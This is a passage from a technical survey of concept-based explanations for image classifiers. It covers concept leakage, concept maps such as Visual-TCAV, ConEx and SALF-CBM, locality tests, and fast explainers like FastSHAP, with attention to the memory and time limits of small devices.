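The difference may matter for PartImageNet, where Alshami and colleagues suggest that near-perfect concept accuracy limits leakage in the soft models. That is hard to reconcile with those models' lead of about 60 points over the classifier trained on true concepts. An average over single concepts could understate the information in all 40 scores together. Mutual information is also difficult to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* that the stability of their measure depended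 on the classifier used to estimate it.

Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler test, which a developer could run on any soft bottleneck. They rounded a model's concept scores to 0 or 1 and recomputed the decision. Rounding changes no yes-or-no answer, so any lost accuracy must have depended on the finer values. One label-free bottleneck's accuracy fell from 71.9% to 53.6% after supposedly perfect correction of every concept, and rounding its own scores caused a similar drop. Some of the loss may be legitimate, since a score of 0.55 for "ragged border" also reflects doubt about the border. But models with reliable concept labels gained more from the true values than from their own rounded answers.

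Park found a similar problem on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Correcting 50 of 143 concepts lowered a label-free bottleneck's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8% and raised a hard bottleneck's from 86.8% to 89.3%. The "correct" values came from CLIP, so the test does not show how either model would respond to a person's corrections.

### Remedies and their price

Hard scores remove the small differences that carry leaked information. Alshami and colleagues measured almost no leakage in their hard models. How much accuracy these models lose depends on the concept list. They lost almost none on CUB, 10 to 31 percentage points on Pascal-Part, and more than 60 on PartImageNet. A large drop is useful to the developer because it shows that the list is incomplete.

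Concepts can still carry unintended information after their scores are rounded to yes or no. Three yes-or-no answers have eight combinations, enough to encode seven diagnoses regardless of what the questions are supposed to mean. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the digits than one might expect.

A side channel gives the decision layer extra, unnamed activations. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, so an accurate model needs a side channel or something similar. On a version of CUB with only 22 concepts, a bottleneck with 500 unnamed units reached 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck without them.

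Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel prevents clean interventions, because it may carry the same concept that the user corrects. Espinosa Zarlenga reduces this problem with an extra training loss that penalises wrong decisions made after the true concept values replace the predicted ones. With this loss, corrections improved the large model's decisions. On average, 4.3 of the model's five largest weights for each class matched those of the independent bottleneck, compared with 2.0 without the loss. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starting values shared 4.5 of their five largest weights.

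This is good evidence that the named concepts kept their role. It does not show how much of each decision came from the unnamed units, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. With a linear decision layer, a device can add up the unnamed units' contributions and show the total separately, for example as "other evidence", so users can see when the named concepts explain only a small part of the result.

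Regularisation penalises leakage during training. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* added such a penalty to an existing method. The penalty cut leakage by up to 97% on the DBpedia dataset, where accuracy rose by 8.7%, and left accuracy unchanged on a news dataset. In the same comparison, independent training produced good concept scores but less accurate decisions. However, a penalty has to target the right quantity. Mahinpei and colleagues removed the correlations between concept representations but could still predict one concept from another's representation, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

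### What the bottleneck guarantees

In a bottleneck without a side channel, the decision depends on the picture only through the concept scores. Two pictures with identical scores always get the same decision, and changing a score has exactly the effect that the decision layer specifies. This guarantee covers the numbers that the decision layer receives, which may differ from what the device displays. If a device displays "hair: no" while the network uses 0.09, two pictures with the same display can get different diagnoses. This can also happen with embeddings, because the device displays one probability while the decision layer receives a whole vector.

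The guarantee does not cover whether the concepts are named correctly. If a programmer swapped the labels "ragged border" and "hair" on the screen, every diagnosis would stay the same. An intervention can test a unit's causal role in the network, but testing its name requires comparing its scores with pictures known to contain or lack the concept. Zhang and colleagues tested a post hoc bottleneck on RIVAL-10, a collection of pictures with ten classes and 18 labelled attributes. The bottleneck classified 90.2% of the pictures correctly, but its highest-scoring concepts matched the true ones only 40.0% of the time.

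High concept accuracy can mislead if concepts and classes always occur together in the test pictures. Most of the models that Alshami and colleagues trained on CUB got 95% or 96% of the concepts right on ordinary photographs. But when a bird in a synthetic picture had one attribute that its species normally lacks, the models detected that attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, worse than chance. They had probably learned which attributes belong to each species and reported those. An equivalent test for the skin classifier would need harmless moles with ragged borders and melanomas with smooth ones.

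## Maps of where a concept appears in an image

A concept score can show that a network registered a ragged border, but not where, because average pooling discards location. The last feature map still holds that information when the forward pass ends. A device can therefore compute the score separately at each position instead of once from the averages:

$$C(i,j) = v\cdot A(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{576} v_k\,A_k(i,j), \qquad \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} C(i,j) = v\cdot p$$

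The simplest concept map is a class activation map with the concept vector $v$ in place of the class weights. The map's average equals the concept score. Computing maps for 20 concepts takes about 564,000 multiply-adds, or 1% of the forward pass, which would add an estimated 2.6 ms on the 216 MHz microcontroller.

### Presence and contribution

A network can detect a concept without using it to score a particular class. Suppose a feature map has 2 × 2 positions and two channels. The vector $v$ for "ragged border" is (0.6, 0.8), and the class weights $w_c$ are (−1, 2) for melanoma and (0.4, −0.3) for a harmless mole. Each position contributes $(w_c\cdot v)\,C(i,j)/4$ to a class's logit along the concept direction, where $C(i,j)$ is the concept map's value at that position. The product $w_c\cdot v$ is 1.0 for melanoma and 0 for the mole, so the concept direction can change the melanoma logit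 but not the mole logit.

| Position | Activations | Concept map | Whole position's effect on the melanoma logit | Concept's effect on the melanoma logit | Concept's effect on the mole logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | (5, 5) | 7 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Top right | (10, 0) | 6 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | (0, 5) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The concept map is the same for both diagnoses, but the concept adds 4.25 to the melanoma logit and nothing to the mole logit. At the top right, the concept raises the melanoma logit by 1.5 while everything else there lowers it by 4. Laying a concept map over a class activation map would therefore not reveal the concept's contribution.

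The top right position also shows a weakness of the dot product. A single very active channel can produce a high concept value even when the activations point in a rather different direction from the concept vector. The cosine similarity there is 0.6, compared with 0.99 at the top left, but the activations are so large that the concept value is nearly as high.

### Visual-TCAV

The raw values also have no natural scale, so it is unclear whether a 4 means that the concept is present. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) sets the scale with the pictures that define the concept. The method needs a trained convolutional network, a chosen layer, example pictures of the concept and negative examples. For each concept, the experiments used 30 pictures from search engines, 120 from a texture collection or 200 from an image generator. The negatives for ImageNet were 500 random pictures.

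The method's concept vector is a difference of averages. Averaging this vector over all positions gives one weight per channel. The concept map is the sum of the channels multiplied by these weights, with negative values set to zero.

To set the scale, the method computes a map for every concept example and takes the map's contraharmonic mean, which is the sum of the squared values divided by the sum of the values. This mean gives more weight to large values. For the map in the table it is 101/17, or about 5.9, while the ordinary mean is 4.25. The median of these means over all the concept examples becomes 1 on the new scale, and the median for the negative examples becomes 0. If the two medians were 6 and 2, a raw value of 4 would become 0.5.

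A second calculation estimates the concept's contribution to a class:

$$\text{attribution} = \sum_{i,j} \tilde C(i,j)\sum_k \tilde v_k\, G_k(i,j)$$

Here $\tilde C$ is the scaled concept map, and $\tilde v_k$ is the weight of channel $k$, scaled to between 0 and 1 after negative weights are set to zero. $G_k$ is the channel's share of the class logit, computed with integrated gradients in 300 steps from an all-zero feature map to the real one. For networks with more than two classes, the method keeps only the positive shares, so it cannot show that a concept lowered a class's logit. The attributions of different concepts can overlap, so they need not add up to the logit.

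De Santis and colleagues applied the method to three ImageNet classifiers and to a network that classified celebrity portraits by gender. One network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. Explaining one picture at seven layers took 1 to 2 minutes on a desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 4060 Ti graphics card. If the device uses only the last feature map, most of this computation is unnecessary on the example network, because the class weights supply the gradient for every step.

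To test the attributions, the researchers trained five small networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. Depending on the network, between 0% and 100% of the training pictures carried a tag, such as a "Z" in a purple square for zebras. The researchers then put the wrong tags on 200 test pictures per class. A network must have relied on the object if it still answered correctly, and on the tag if it failed. The attributions closely matched these results, while ordinary TCAV scores for the objects barely changed across the first four networks.

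The zebra tag was an exception. The network trained on fully tagged pictures ignored the "Z" and called anything without a "C" or "T" tag a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution of almost zero. But no concept map could have shown why the network chose zebra, because an absent tag has no location to highlight.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the network's own channels, so the method needs no concept examples. Its inputs are a finished network, a picture, an output class and one or more channels to explain. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units at each layer in proportion to their contributions. Concept relevance propagation adds a filter:

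$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,\delta_j\,R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance that has reached unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the sum of these contributions. The filter $\delta_j$ is 1 for the chosen channels and 0 for all others in that layer. In the 2 × 2 example, the melanoma logit of 1.25 is the sum of −3.75 from the first channel and 5.0 from the second. Choosing the second channel keeps 2.5 at each of the two left positions and discards the rest. The backward pass then carries these amounts down to the pixels.

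Each concept map takes one filtered backward pass. If the software has to find the most relevant channels, it runs an unfiltered pass first. Achtibat and colleagues describe the local explanations as nearly instantaneous, but they worked with ordinary computers. An edge device would also have to store the activations that a backward pass needs. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) applies the same filter to networks that outline or locate objects.

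A channel has no name, so the method searches a picture collection for the examples in which that channel was most relevant to a class, and a person looks at them to identify the concept. This can reveal differences that activations alone don't show. In VGG-16, several channels responded to buttons in pictures of both laptops and remote controls. The channels for round buttons counted towards "remote control" and against "laptop", and a channel for rectangular keys did the opposite.

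Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. They trained one network to rely on a black border around pictures and another not to, and asked 25 crowd workers per method whether the border had affected a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, the workers were right in 89.1% of the cases where it had and 72.6% of the cases where it had not. Accuracy was 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, and close to chance with integrated gradients. The workers knew which fault to look for, so the task was easier than finding an unknown one. They also rated concept relevance propagation as the least clear method, although they answered most accurately with it.

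### ConEx

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, ICML, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and Grounded-SAM, a network that outlines whatever a text describes, searches the pictures for them. ConEx keeps an attribute if Grounded-SAM finds it in at least 15% of the class's pictures and the outlines overlap enough with the object. This left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet, 348 for CUB and 189 for a dog-breed dataset.

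ConEx then builds each concept vector from 100 outlined segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. To avoid the distortion from grey filling, ConEx passes the outline through the network along with the picture and keeps only activations from inside the outline at every layer. The vector is again a difference of averages.

For a new picture, ConEx computes a concept map $M_k$ much like Visual-TCAV's and multiplies it, position by position, by the relevance of the concept's channels to the class. Layer-wise relevance propagation supplies this relevance, so a region stands out only if the concept is present there and the channels matter. A masking step then sets the concept's overall weight:

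$$w_k = \frac{P_c(x)-P_c(x\setminus k)}{P_c(x)}$$

$P_c(x)$ is the class probability for the whole image, and $P_c(x\setminus k)$ is the probability after ConEx blacks out every region where the concept map is above its mean. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. The final heatmap is the sum of the weighted maps of all the class's concepts. Computing it takes one forward pass, one backward pass and one more forward pass per concept.

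The researchers ran all their experiments on NVIDIA A100 server processors. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ConEx had an insertion score of 59.1 and a deletion score of 8.5, compared with 54.8 and 12.7 for Grad-CAM. These tests somewhat favour ConEx, as they do Score-CAM, because both methods also set their weights by masking. On FunnyBirds, a more independent test that uses computer-generated birds with removable parts, ConEx scored 0.64 for correctness and Grad-CAM scored 0.56. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, so 0.64 corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.28 between a part's importance in the explanation and the effect of removing it.

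Elisha and colleagues propose two measures of concept quality. Vector-concept match is the average cosine similarity between a concept vector and the activations of new segments that show the concept. Concept-class match is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the gradient of the class logit. For ResNet-50, ConEx scored 0.68 on vector-concept match and 0.28 on concept-class match, while ACE, the older discovery method, scored 0.53 and 0.23.

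Neither measure shows that a vector is specific to its concept. Vector-concept match uses only segments that contain the concept, so a vector that resembled every segment would also score well. Comparing the vector with segments that lack the concept would reveal this. Concept-class match is higher for vectors that favour the class, so an accurate vector for an irrelevant concept would score low. On the example network, concept-class match is the cosine between $v$ and the class weights.

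The segments seem to help, since replacing them with whole pictures lowered vector-concept match from 0.68 to 0.59, averaged over three networks. In another comparison, using Grad-CAM instead of relevance propagation made the results only slightly worse, with insertion falling from 59.2 to 58.7 and deletion rising from 8.3 to 8.9. This matters for small devices because the example network can compute Grad-CAM without a backward pass, although the masking step would still require repeated forward passes. ConEx also produces no maps for individual pictures in vision transformers, where every patch exchanges information with all the others.

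### SALF-CBM

In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) make the concept map part of the decision. Their spatially aware, label-free concept bottleneck model (SALF-CBM) is built from a trained network, its training images and a list of concepts from a language model, and needs no concept labels. To locate each concept, they draw a red circle at each of 49 positions in a training image in turn, which focuses CLIP on that region, and use CLIP to score how well each concept fits. The scores form a 7 × 7 target map for each concept.

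A 1 × 1 convolution then learns to reproduce the target maps from the network's last feature map. It applies the same weights at every position, so it computes the dot product described at the start of this section, with one learned vector per concept. The network pools each map into one score, and a linear layer computes the class from the scores. On the device, one forward pass produces both the maps and the prediction, without CLIP. The concept layer has 11,520 weights for 20 concepts on the example network, the same number as a concept layer that produces no maps.

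| Network | CUB, 370 concepts | Places365, 2,544 concepts | ImageNet, 4,741 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier label-free bottleneck, sparse decision layer | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| SALF-CBM, sparse decision layer | 74.4% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| SALF-CBM, full decision layer | 76.2% | 49.4% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary network, full decision layer | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |

The maps therefore reduce accuracy little or not at all. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the maps' quality on 4,276 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects. SALF-CBM assigned 76.9% of pixels correctly to object or background, compared with 71.3% for Grad-CAM. The test used class names as concepts, so the result applies to whole objects such as geese. It does not show that the model can locate a part such as a beak, which may be smaller than one square of a 7 × 7 grid.

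Users can also edit a map. In one picture, the model mistook a traffic light for a parking meter. Raising the values for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" in the region of the lights corrected the answer. If the model pools each map by averaging, the same edit elsewhere in the picture would have had the same effect, because the decision layer doesn't receive the locations.

The researchers also ran the model frame by frame on short videos, where its map followed a football even when the ball was partly hidden. They did not report how fast the model ran. *CE-FAM* (2025) describes a related method that learns from a vision-language model and can locate concepts whose names did not appear in its training.

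### Scores that depend on the wrong pixels

A concept bottleneck model may compute its score for "beak" from pixels far from the beak. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) say that a model respects locality if a concept's score depends only on the region that shows the concept. They first tested this on simple pictures with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. The shapes were independent of one another, so the pixels at one position were no help in identifying the shape at another.

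All the networks identified every shape correctly. The researchers then searched for the changes outside a shape's region that would most alter its score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score changed by at least 0.4 even in networks with three layers, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven. The score changed more in deeper networks even when the researchers kept the number of parameters constant.

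Such a search finds the worst possible change, which may never occur in a real picture, so the same researchers also blacked out parts of pictures. For each concept, they compared blacking out its own region with blacking out the region of an unrelated concept. Covering the concept's own region should strongly affect a model that respects locality, while covering the unrelated region should barely affect it.

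| Model and pictures | Change after covering the concept's region | Change after covering another region |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, simple shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Standard bottleneck, everyday objects (COCO) | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Standard bottleneck, birds (CUB) | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Label-free bottleneck, birds (CUB) | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings, birds (CUB) | 0.035 | 0.034 |

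The bottleneck's concept predictions depended on the right locations in images of simple shapes, but hardly depended on location in images of birds. In one picture, covering the tail did not change the predicted tail colour, which the model could infer from the head and body. Concept embeddings reacted less to both kinds of covering, so they were more stable but no more tied to a concept's location. Training on more combinations of concepts made each concept's score depend less on the other concepts in a picture. Weight penalties and training against deliberate changes could not bring the worst-case change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

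Like a class activation map, a concept map may highlight the beak's position even though the activations there depend on the bird's back. This limits what the map can prove, and it is a separate problem from leakage. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) still described accurate localisation in label-free bottlenecks as an unresolved challenge.

### SL-CBM

Zhang and colleagues designed SL-CBM to improve locality through training. CLIP's image encoder produces features for each part of the image and a summary of the whole. A 1 × 1 convolution turns the local features into concept maps, and a cross-attention module learns to combine these maps with the summary's similarity to each concept. A linear layer computes the class from the resulting scores. In the same forward pass, the model sums the concept maps, weighted by the class weights, to get a class map.

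Training rewards correct classes and correct concepts, and an entropy penalty favours sparse maps. None of these terms uses outlines of the concepts, so the model isn't directly trained to locate a concept such as a tail. Zhang and colleagues used outlines only for testing, on 5,286 pictures from RIVAL-10. Intersection over union divides the area shared by the map and the true region by the total area they cover together. The paper's "compact" version divides the shared area by the map's area alone, which gives the fraction of the highlighted area that lies inside the true region.

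| Model, all with a ViT-B/16 transformer | Correct concepts | Intersection over union | Highlighted area in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc bottleneck | 40.0% | 4.7% | 13.9% |
| CSS, an earlier CLIP-based bottleneck | 85.7% | 17.1% | 39.3% |
| SL-CBM | 90.2% | 16.2% | 44.6% |

SL-CBM's maps are more precise than those of CSS but overlap slightly less with the true regions. More than half of the area they highlight is still outside those regions. A rough estimate from the average precision and overlap is that they cover only about a fifth of a typical concept. The comparison also mixes the effect of the model with that of the mapping method, because the other models produce no maps of their own. The researchers made maps for them with Grad-CAM, which they found unreliable on transformers.

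On CUB, SL-CBM was the only one of three models whose decisions improved when the researchers corrected its concepts, which suggests that its scores are closer to the named concepts. But Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test of covering unrelated regions, so it is unknown how much less the scores depend on distant pixels. The summary of the whole picture also enters every score, so part of an SL-CBM score may come from information that its map does not show. In SALF-CBM with average pooling, by contrast, a concept map adds up to its score.

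### Naming regions without training

In *Low-cost concept-based localized explanations*, Fernández-Gutiérrez, Bello and colleagues (2026) tested whether general multimodal models, which process pictures and text, can label image regions without training for the task. They cropped objects and parts using the boxes in existing datasets, enlarged each crop to 512 × 512 pixels and asked the model for a one-word name. For PASCAL-Part, the model had to choose from a list. ADE20K has about 3,000 labels, too many for the prompt, so the model named the region freely and a text encoder found the closest label.

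| Model | Memory | PASCAL-Part, objects | PASCAL-Part, parts | ADE20K, objects | ADE20K, parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 4.7 GB | 62.2% | 15.5% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 8.0 GB | 79.2% | 37.7% | 14.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | 15 GB | 81.0% | 41.5% | 19.3% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 21 GB | 88.6% | 51.1% | 26.6% | 43.7% |

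The best model named nearly nine in ten objects but only half the parts, even though it was given boxes showing where to look. Exact matching also counts some reasonable synonyms as errors, which affects the ADE20K results most.

None of these models fits on a microcontroller or in the 4 GB of an iPhone 11. The smallest could fit on an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano if the operating system and the classifier leave enough room, but it is also the one that gets most parts wrong. A Jetson Thor with 128 GB has enough memory for any of them. These estimates consider only memory capacity, because the researchers measured neither speed nor performance on edge hardware.

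Labels from a multimodal model such as Qwen would not explain a classifier. If a saliency map highlights a region and Qwen labels it "beak", the label describes what Qwen recognised there, but the classifier may have used the colour of the feathers behind it. Multimodal models are more useful before installation, when they can help developers label examples for concept vectors or bottlenecks.

### Candidates for real-time use

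The estimates below again assume 20 ms for a forward pass, 40 ms for a backward pass, and five concepts per picture. They don't include drawing the maps or storing any extra data for a backward pass.

| Method | Passes on the device | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product at each position | 1 forward | just over 20 ms |
| Visual-TCAV, map only | 1 forward | just over 20 ms |
| Visual-TCAV, attribution at an earlier layer | 1 forward, then 300 forward and backward through the later layers | up to 18 s |
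| SALF-CBM | 1 forward | just over 20 ms |
| SL-CBM | 1 forward through CLIP's image encoder | depends on the encoder |
| ConEx | 6 forward, 1 backward | 160 ms |
| Concept relevance propagation | 1 forward, 6 backward | 260 ms |

The dot product, Visual-TCAV's map and SALF-CBM are the best candidates for video, and they would also suit a microcontroller that classifies one picture a second. On the example network, the same is true of Visual-TCAV's attribution if it uses the last feature map. SL-CBM needs only one pass, but its usual encoder is far too large for a microcontroller. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version on the smaller ResNet-18. ConEx and concept relevance propagation could explain a single picture on request on a phone or an embedded board if the software can compute the backward pass.

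The dot product is the easiest method to add to a finished classifier, but the network may not use the concept it highlights. Multiplying the map by $w_c\cdot v$ shows the contribution of that direction with almost no extra computation. SALF-CBM requires a new concept layer and a new decision layer, but its concept scores determine the class.

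## Fitting an explanation into the time and memory of a small device

Most of the work behind a concept explanation is the same for every picture. A developer can do that part once on a workstation and install only the results on the device. The device then computes only a few dot products per picture, using activations that the prediction has already produced.

### Work before installation and work on the device

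For each concept, the developer takes these steps before installation:

1. Compute a concept vector $v$ from the pooled features of pictures with and without the concept.
2. Check on held-back pictures that the vector separates the two groups.
3. Compute $w_c\cdot v$ for every class, and the average concept score of the pictures without the concept.
4. Round the vector to 8 bits, repeat the check, and store everything in Flash with the concept's name.

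For each new picture, the device takes these steps:

1. Run the forward pass and keep the last feature map in memory.
2. Compute a concept map with each vector, average it to get the concept score, and subtract the stored average.
3. Multiply the result by $w_c\cdot v$ for the predicted class, and display the concepts with the largest contributions.

A developer can keep the software from overwriting the last feature map by declaring it an extra output of the network. Alternatively, the developer can add the concept vectors to the network as a 1 × 1 convolution with one filter per concept, the kind of layer that SALF-CBM trains. The ordinary software then computes the concept maps along with the logits.

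The vectors work with only one version of the classifier. Retraining changes what the 576 channels respond to, so the developer has to compute the vectors again. Quantisation also shifts the activations slightly, so it is safest to record them from the version that will run on the device. Adding a concept later is easier, because the classifier stays the same and the update is little more than 576 bytes.

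### Ten concepts on the example microcontroller

Computing ten concept maps takes 10 × 49 × 576 = 282,240 multiply-adds, about 0.5% of the 56 million in the forward pass. The maps add an estimated 1.3 ms on the 216 MHz chip. The memory they need depends on how the developer trained the vectors.

| Type of vector | Numbers per concept | Ten concepts at 8 bits | Multiply-adds | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
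| Channel-wise, on pooled features | 576 | 5.8 kB | 5,760 | ten scores |
| Channel-wise, at every position | 576 | 5.8 kB | 282,240 | ten scores and ten maps |
| Flattened | 28,224 | 282 kB | 282,240 | ten scores and ten maps |

The last row follows Kim and colleagues, who flatten a convolutional layer's activations into one long list before training a vector. Ten such vectors would not fit in the 184 kB of SRAM that Dehghani and colleagues left for explanations. Because the vectors never change, the device could read them from Flash, but the 548 kB free there holds only 19 flattened vectors, compared with about 950 channel-wise ones. Nicolson and colleagues showed that flattened vectors can also tie a concept to where it appeared in the example images.

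With channel-wise vectors, working memory is not a problem either. The feature map takes 28 kB at 8 bits. The ten maps add 490 numbers, which take about 2 kB at 32 bits each. They need 32 bits because each is a sum of 576 products of 8-bit numbers, which can exceed 9 million.

### Simplified heatmaps

A class activation map is already small, but it is possible to simplify it further. Dehghani and colleagues compared 67 configurations on the skin-lesion classifier, all computed from the same forward pass. Two of them were plain CAM and Tiny-Saliency, another map made from the last feature map. The other 65 were simplified versions of CAM:

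| Variant | What it does to the 7 × 7 map | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| LR-CAM | divides the side length by a factor and rounds down | 10 |
| Micro-CAM | resizes the map to a chosen side length of at most 7 | 10 |
| Binary-CAM | sets values above a threshold to 1 and the rest to 0 | 9 |
| TopK-CAM | keeps a chosen share of the highest values and sets the rest to 0 | 25 |
| TopK×Binary | applies TopK-CAM and then a threshold | 11 |

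For example, a threshold of 0.5 turns values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 into 0, 0, 1 and 1, while keeping only the top quarter turns them into 0, 0, 0 and 1.0. The 67 configurations produce at most 54 different maps because some settings have the same effect. Dividing 7 by any factor from 4 to 10 leaves a single value, and Micro-CAM sizes from 7 to 10 leave the map unchanged.

The researchers scored each configuration on 2,004 test pictures for faithfulness, which they call fidelity. They based the fidelity score on deletion and insertion scores for the logit, blurring or restoring the 196 patches of each picture in 20 steps. To measure stability, they shifted each picture by a few pixels, added slight noise and measured how similar the new map was to the old one.

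| Map | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Highest 22 of the 49 values | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Binary, threshold 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Reduced to 6 × 6 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Binary, threshold 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Highest single value | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Reduced to 1 × 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Dehghani and colleagues conclude that stability means little without fidelity. A saliency map with the same value at every pixel is perfectly stable because it is identical for every picture, but rescaling turns it into zeros, so it contains no information about the classifier.

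The fidelity score averages three measures, each rescaled across the tested configurations, so a score of 0.05 means close to the worst of the group, not 5% faithful. Two of the three measures come from the same removal curve and add up to about 2.3 for every map in the table. They are therefore nearly the same measurement, which gives the removal test two thirds of the weight. The 6 × 6 map had the best result when patches were restored, slightly ahead of plain CAM, but its overall score is much lower.

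None of the simplified maps saves computing time, because the device has to compute the plain map first. In the study's timings, simplification added 0.005 to 0.2 ms to a batch of 16 pictures, which took 43 to 45 ms in total. The time for plain CAM alone varied by about 2 ms between runs. These times come from the computer used for the experiments, so they do not show how long a microcontroller would take.

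The memory savings are also doubtful. The study estimates that CAM needs about 28 kB, the size of the last feature map, and that Micro-CAM needs about 9 kB, the size of a 4 × 4 feature map with the same number of channels. But Micro-CAM shrinks the finished heatmap, so the device still needs the full feature map, which it produces for the prediction anyway. The heatmap shrinks from 49 bytes to 7 if each position needs only one bit. That could help when sending it over a slow radio link but makes little difference in 184 kB of SRAM.

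The study also used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to choose configurations for clinical, small-device and balanced profiles. The model chose plain CAM for all three and added Binary-CAM for the last two. The rules left it little freedom. For the clinical profile, they required the configuration with the highest fidelity and, in a tie, the lowest resource use, which was plain CAM.

This is reasonable evidence that plain CAM is a good default for this classifier, but the classifier was weak. It diagnosed 66.8% of the test pictures correctly, and a program that always answered "mole" would do about as well, because about 67% of the pictures in the collection show ordinary moles. The maps might rank differently for a better network. The researchers did not use a physical microcontroller, and no medical expert assessed the maps.

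### Training a second network to explain the first

Plain CAM cannot be used if the network ends in several non-linear layers or the accelerator returns only the logits. An amortised explainer can still work in these cases. It is a second network, trained in advance to produce an explanation in one forward pass.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train such a network to estimate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among contributors. The Shapley value of a region is the average change in the output when that region becomes visible, over all combinations of the other regions:

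$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{s \,\not\ni\, i}\binom{d-1}{|s|}^{-1}\big(v(s\cup\{i\})-v(s)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the number of regions, $s$ is a set of visible regions with $|s|$ members, and $v(s)$ is the class probability when only those regions are visible. Suppose the melanoma probability is 0.1 with nothing visible, 0.5 with only the lesion's border, 0.3 with only its centre and 0.9 with both. Revealing the border adds 0.4 if the centre is hidden and 0.6 if it is visible, so the border's Shapley value is their average, 0.5. The centre's Shapley value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.8, which is the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

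With two regions, this takes four runs of the network. With a 14 × 14 grid, there are $2^{196}$ combinations, or about $10^{59}$. FastSHAP never computes the exact values, even for training. It repeats these steps instead:

1. Choose a training picture, a class and a random set of regions.
2. Let the explainer predict a contribution for every region.
3. Measure how much the class probability rises when only the chosen regions are visible.
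4. Add up the predicted contributions of those regions.
5. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference between the two results.

In the melanoma example, showing only the border raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5. That is a rise of 0.4, so an explainer that predicts 0.6 for the border is too high by 0.2. The correct value of 0.5 is still too high by 0.1 in this case. But if the training draws the possible sets with the right frequencies, no other division of the total gives a lower average error over them.

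On four tabular datasets, where Jethani and colleagues could compute nearly exact Shapley values, other estimators needed at least 200 runs of the model to match the accuracy of one pass through the explainer. For images, the explainer was a copy of the ResNet-50 classifier with new final layers. It explained 1,000 images in about 2.4 seconds on a server with an NVIDIA V100 processor. On Imagenette, Grad-CAM took 18 seconds and KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, took about 18 hours. Training the explainer took 2.4 hours for Imagenette and 11.6 hours for CIFAR-10.

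FastSHAP's maps were somewhat better than Grad-CAM's. When the researchers removed the highlighted regions first from Imagenette pictures, average accuracy was 0.51 with FastSHAP and 0.52 with Grad-CAM, where lower is better. When they restored those regions first, average accuracy was 0.79 with FastSHAP and 0.74 with Grad-CAM, where higher is better.

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) uses reinforcement learning instead of Shapley values. The paper first appeared as *Fast Explainability via Feasible Concept Sets Generator*, but its explainer scores image patches and pieces of text, which have no concept names. The explainer gives each patch a probability of being kept. In training, it draws random masks with these probabilities and runs the classifier on the masked pictures. The reward for a mask is the class probability divided by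 the number of patches kept, and training makes masks with above-average rewards more likely. An additional term ties the scores for each class to the classifier's probabilities. Without it, the explainer could not distinguish the dog from the cat in one test picture.

On a server with an NVIDIA A100, this explainer took 7.0 seconds for 1,000 pictures, compared with 11.6 for FastSHAP, 14.9 for Grad-CAM and 260 for RISE with 100 masks. When the researchers masked the most important patches first, average accuracy (lower is better) was 0.32 with their method, 0.46 with FastSHAP and 0.55 with Grad-CAM. They had trained their explainer on 1.3 million pictures and FastSHAP on 50,000, but theirs still did better in this test, at 0.36, when both were trained on 50,000. When they masked the least important patches first (higher is better), FastSHAP did better, at 0.71 against 0.69.

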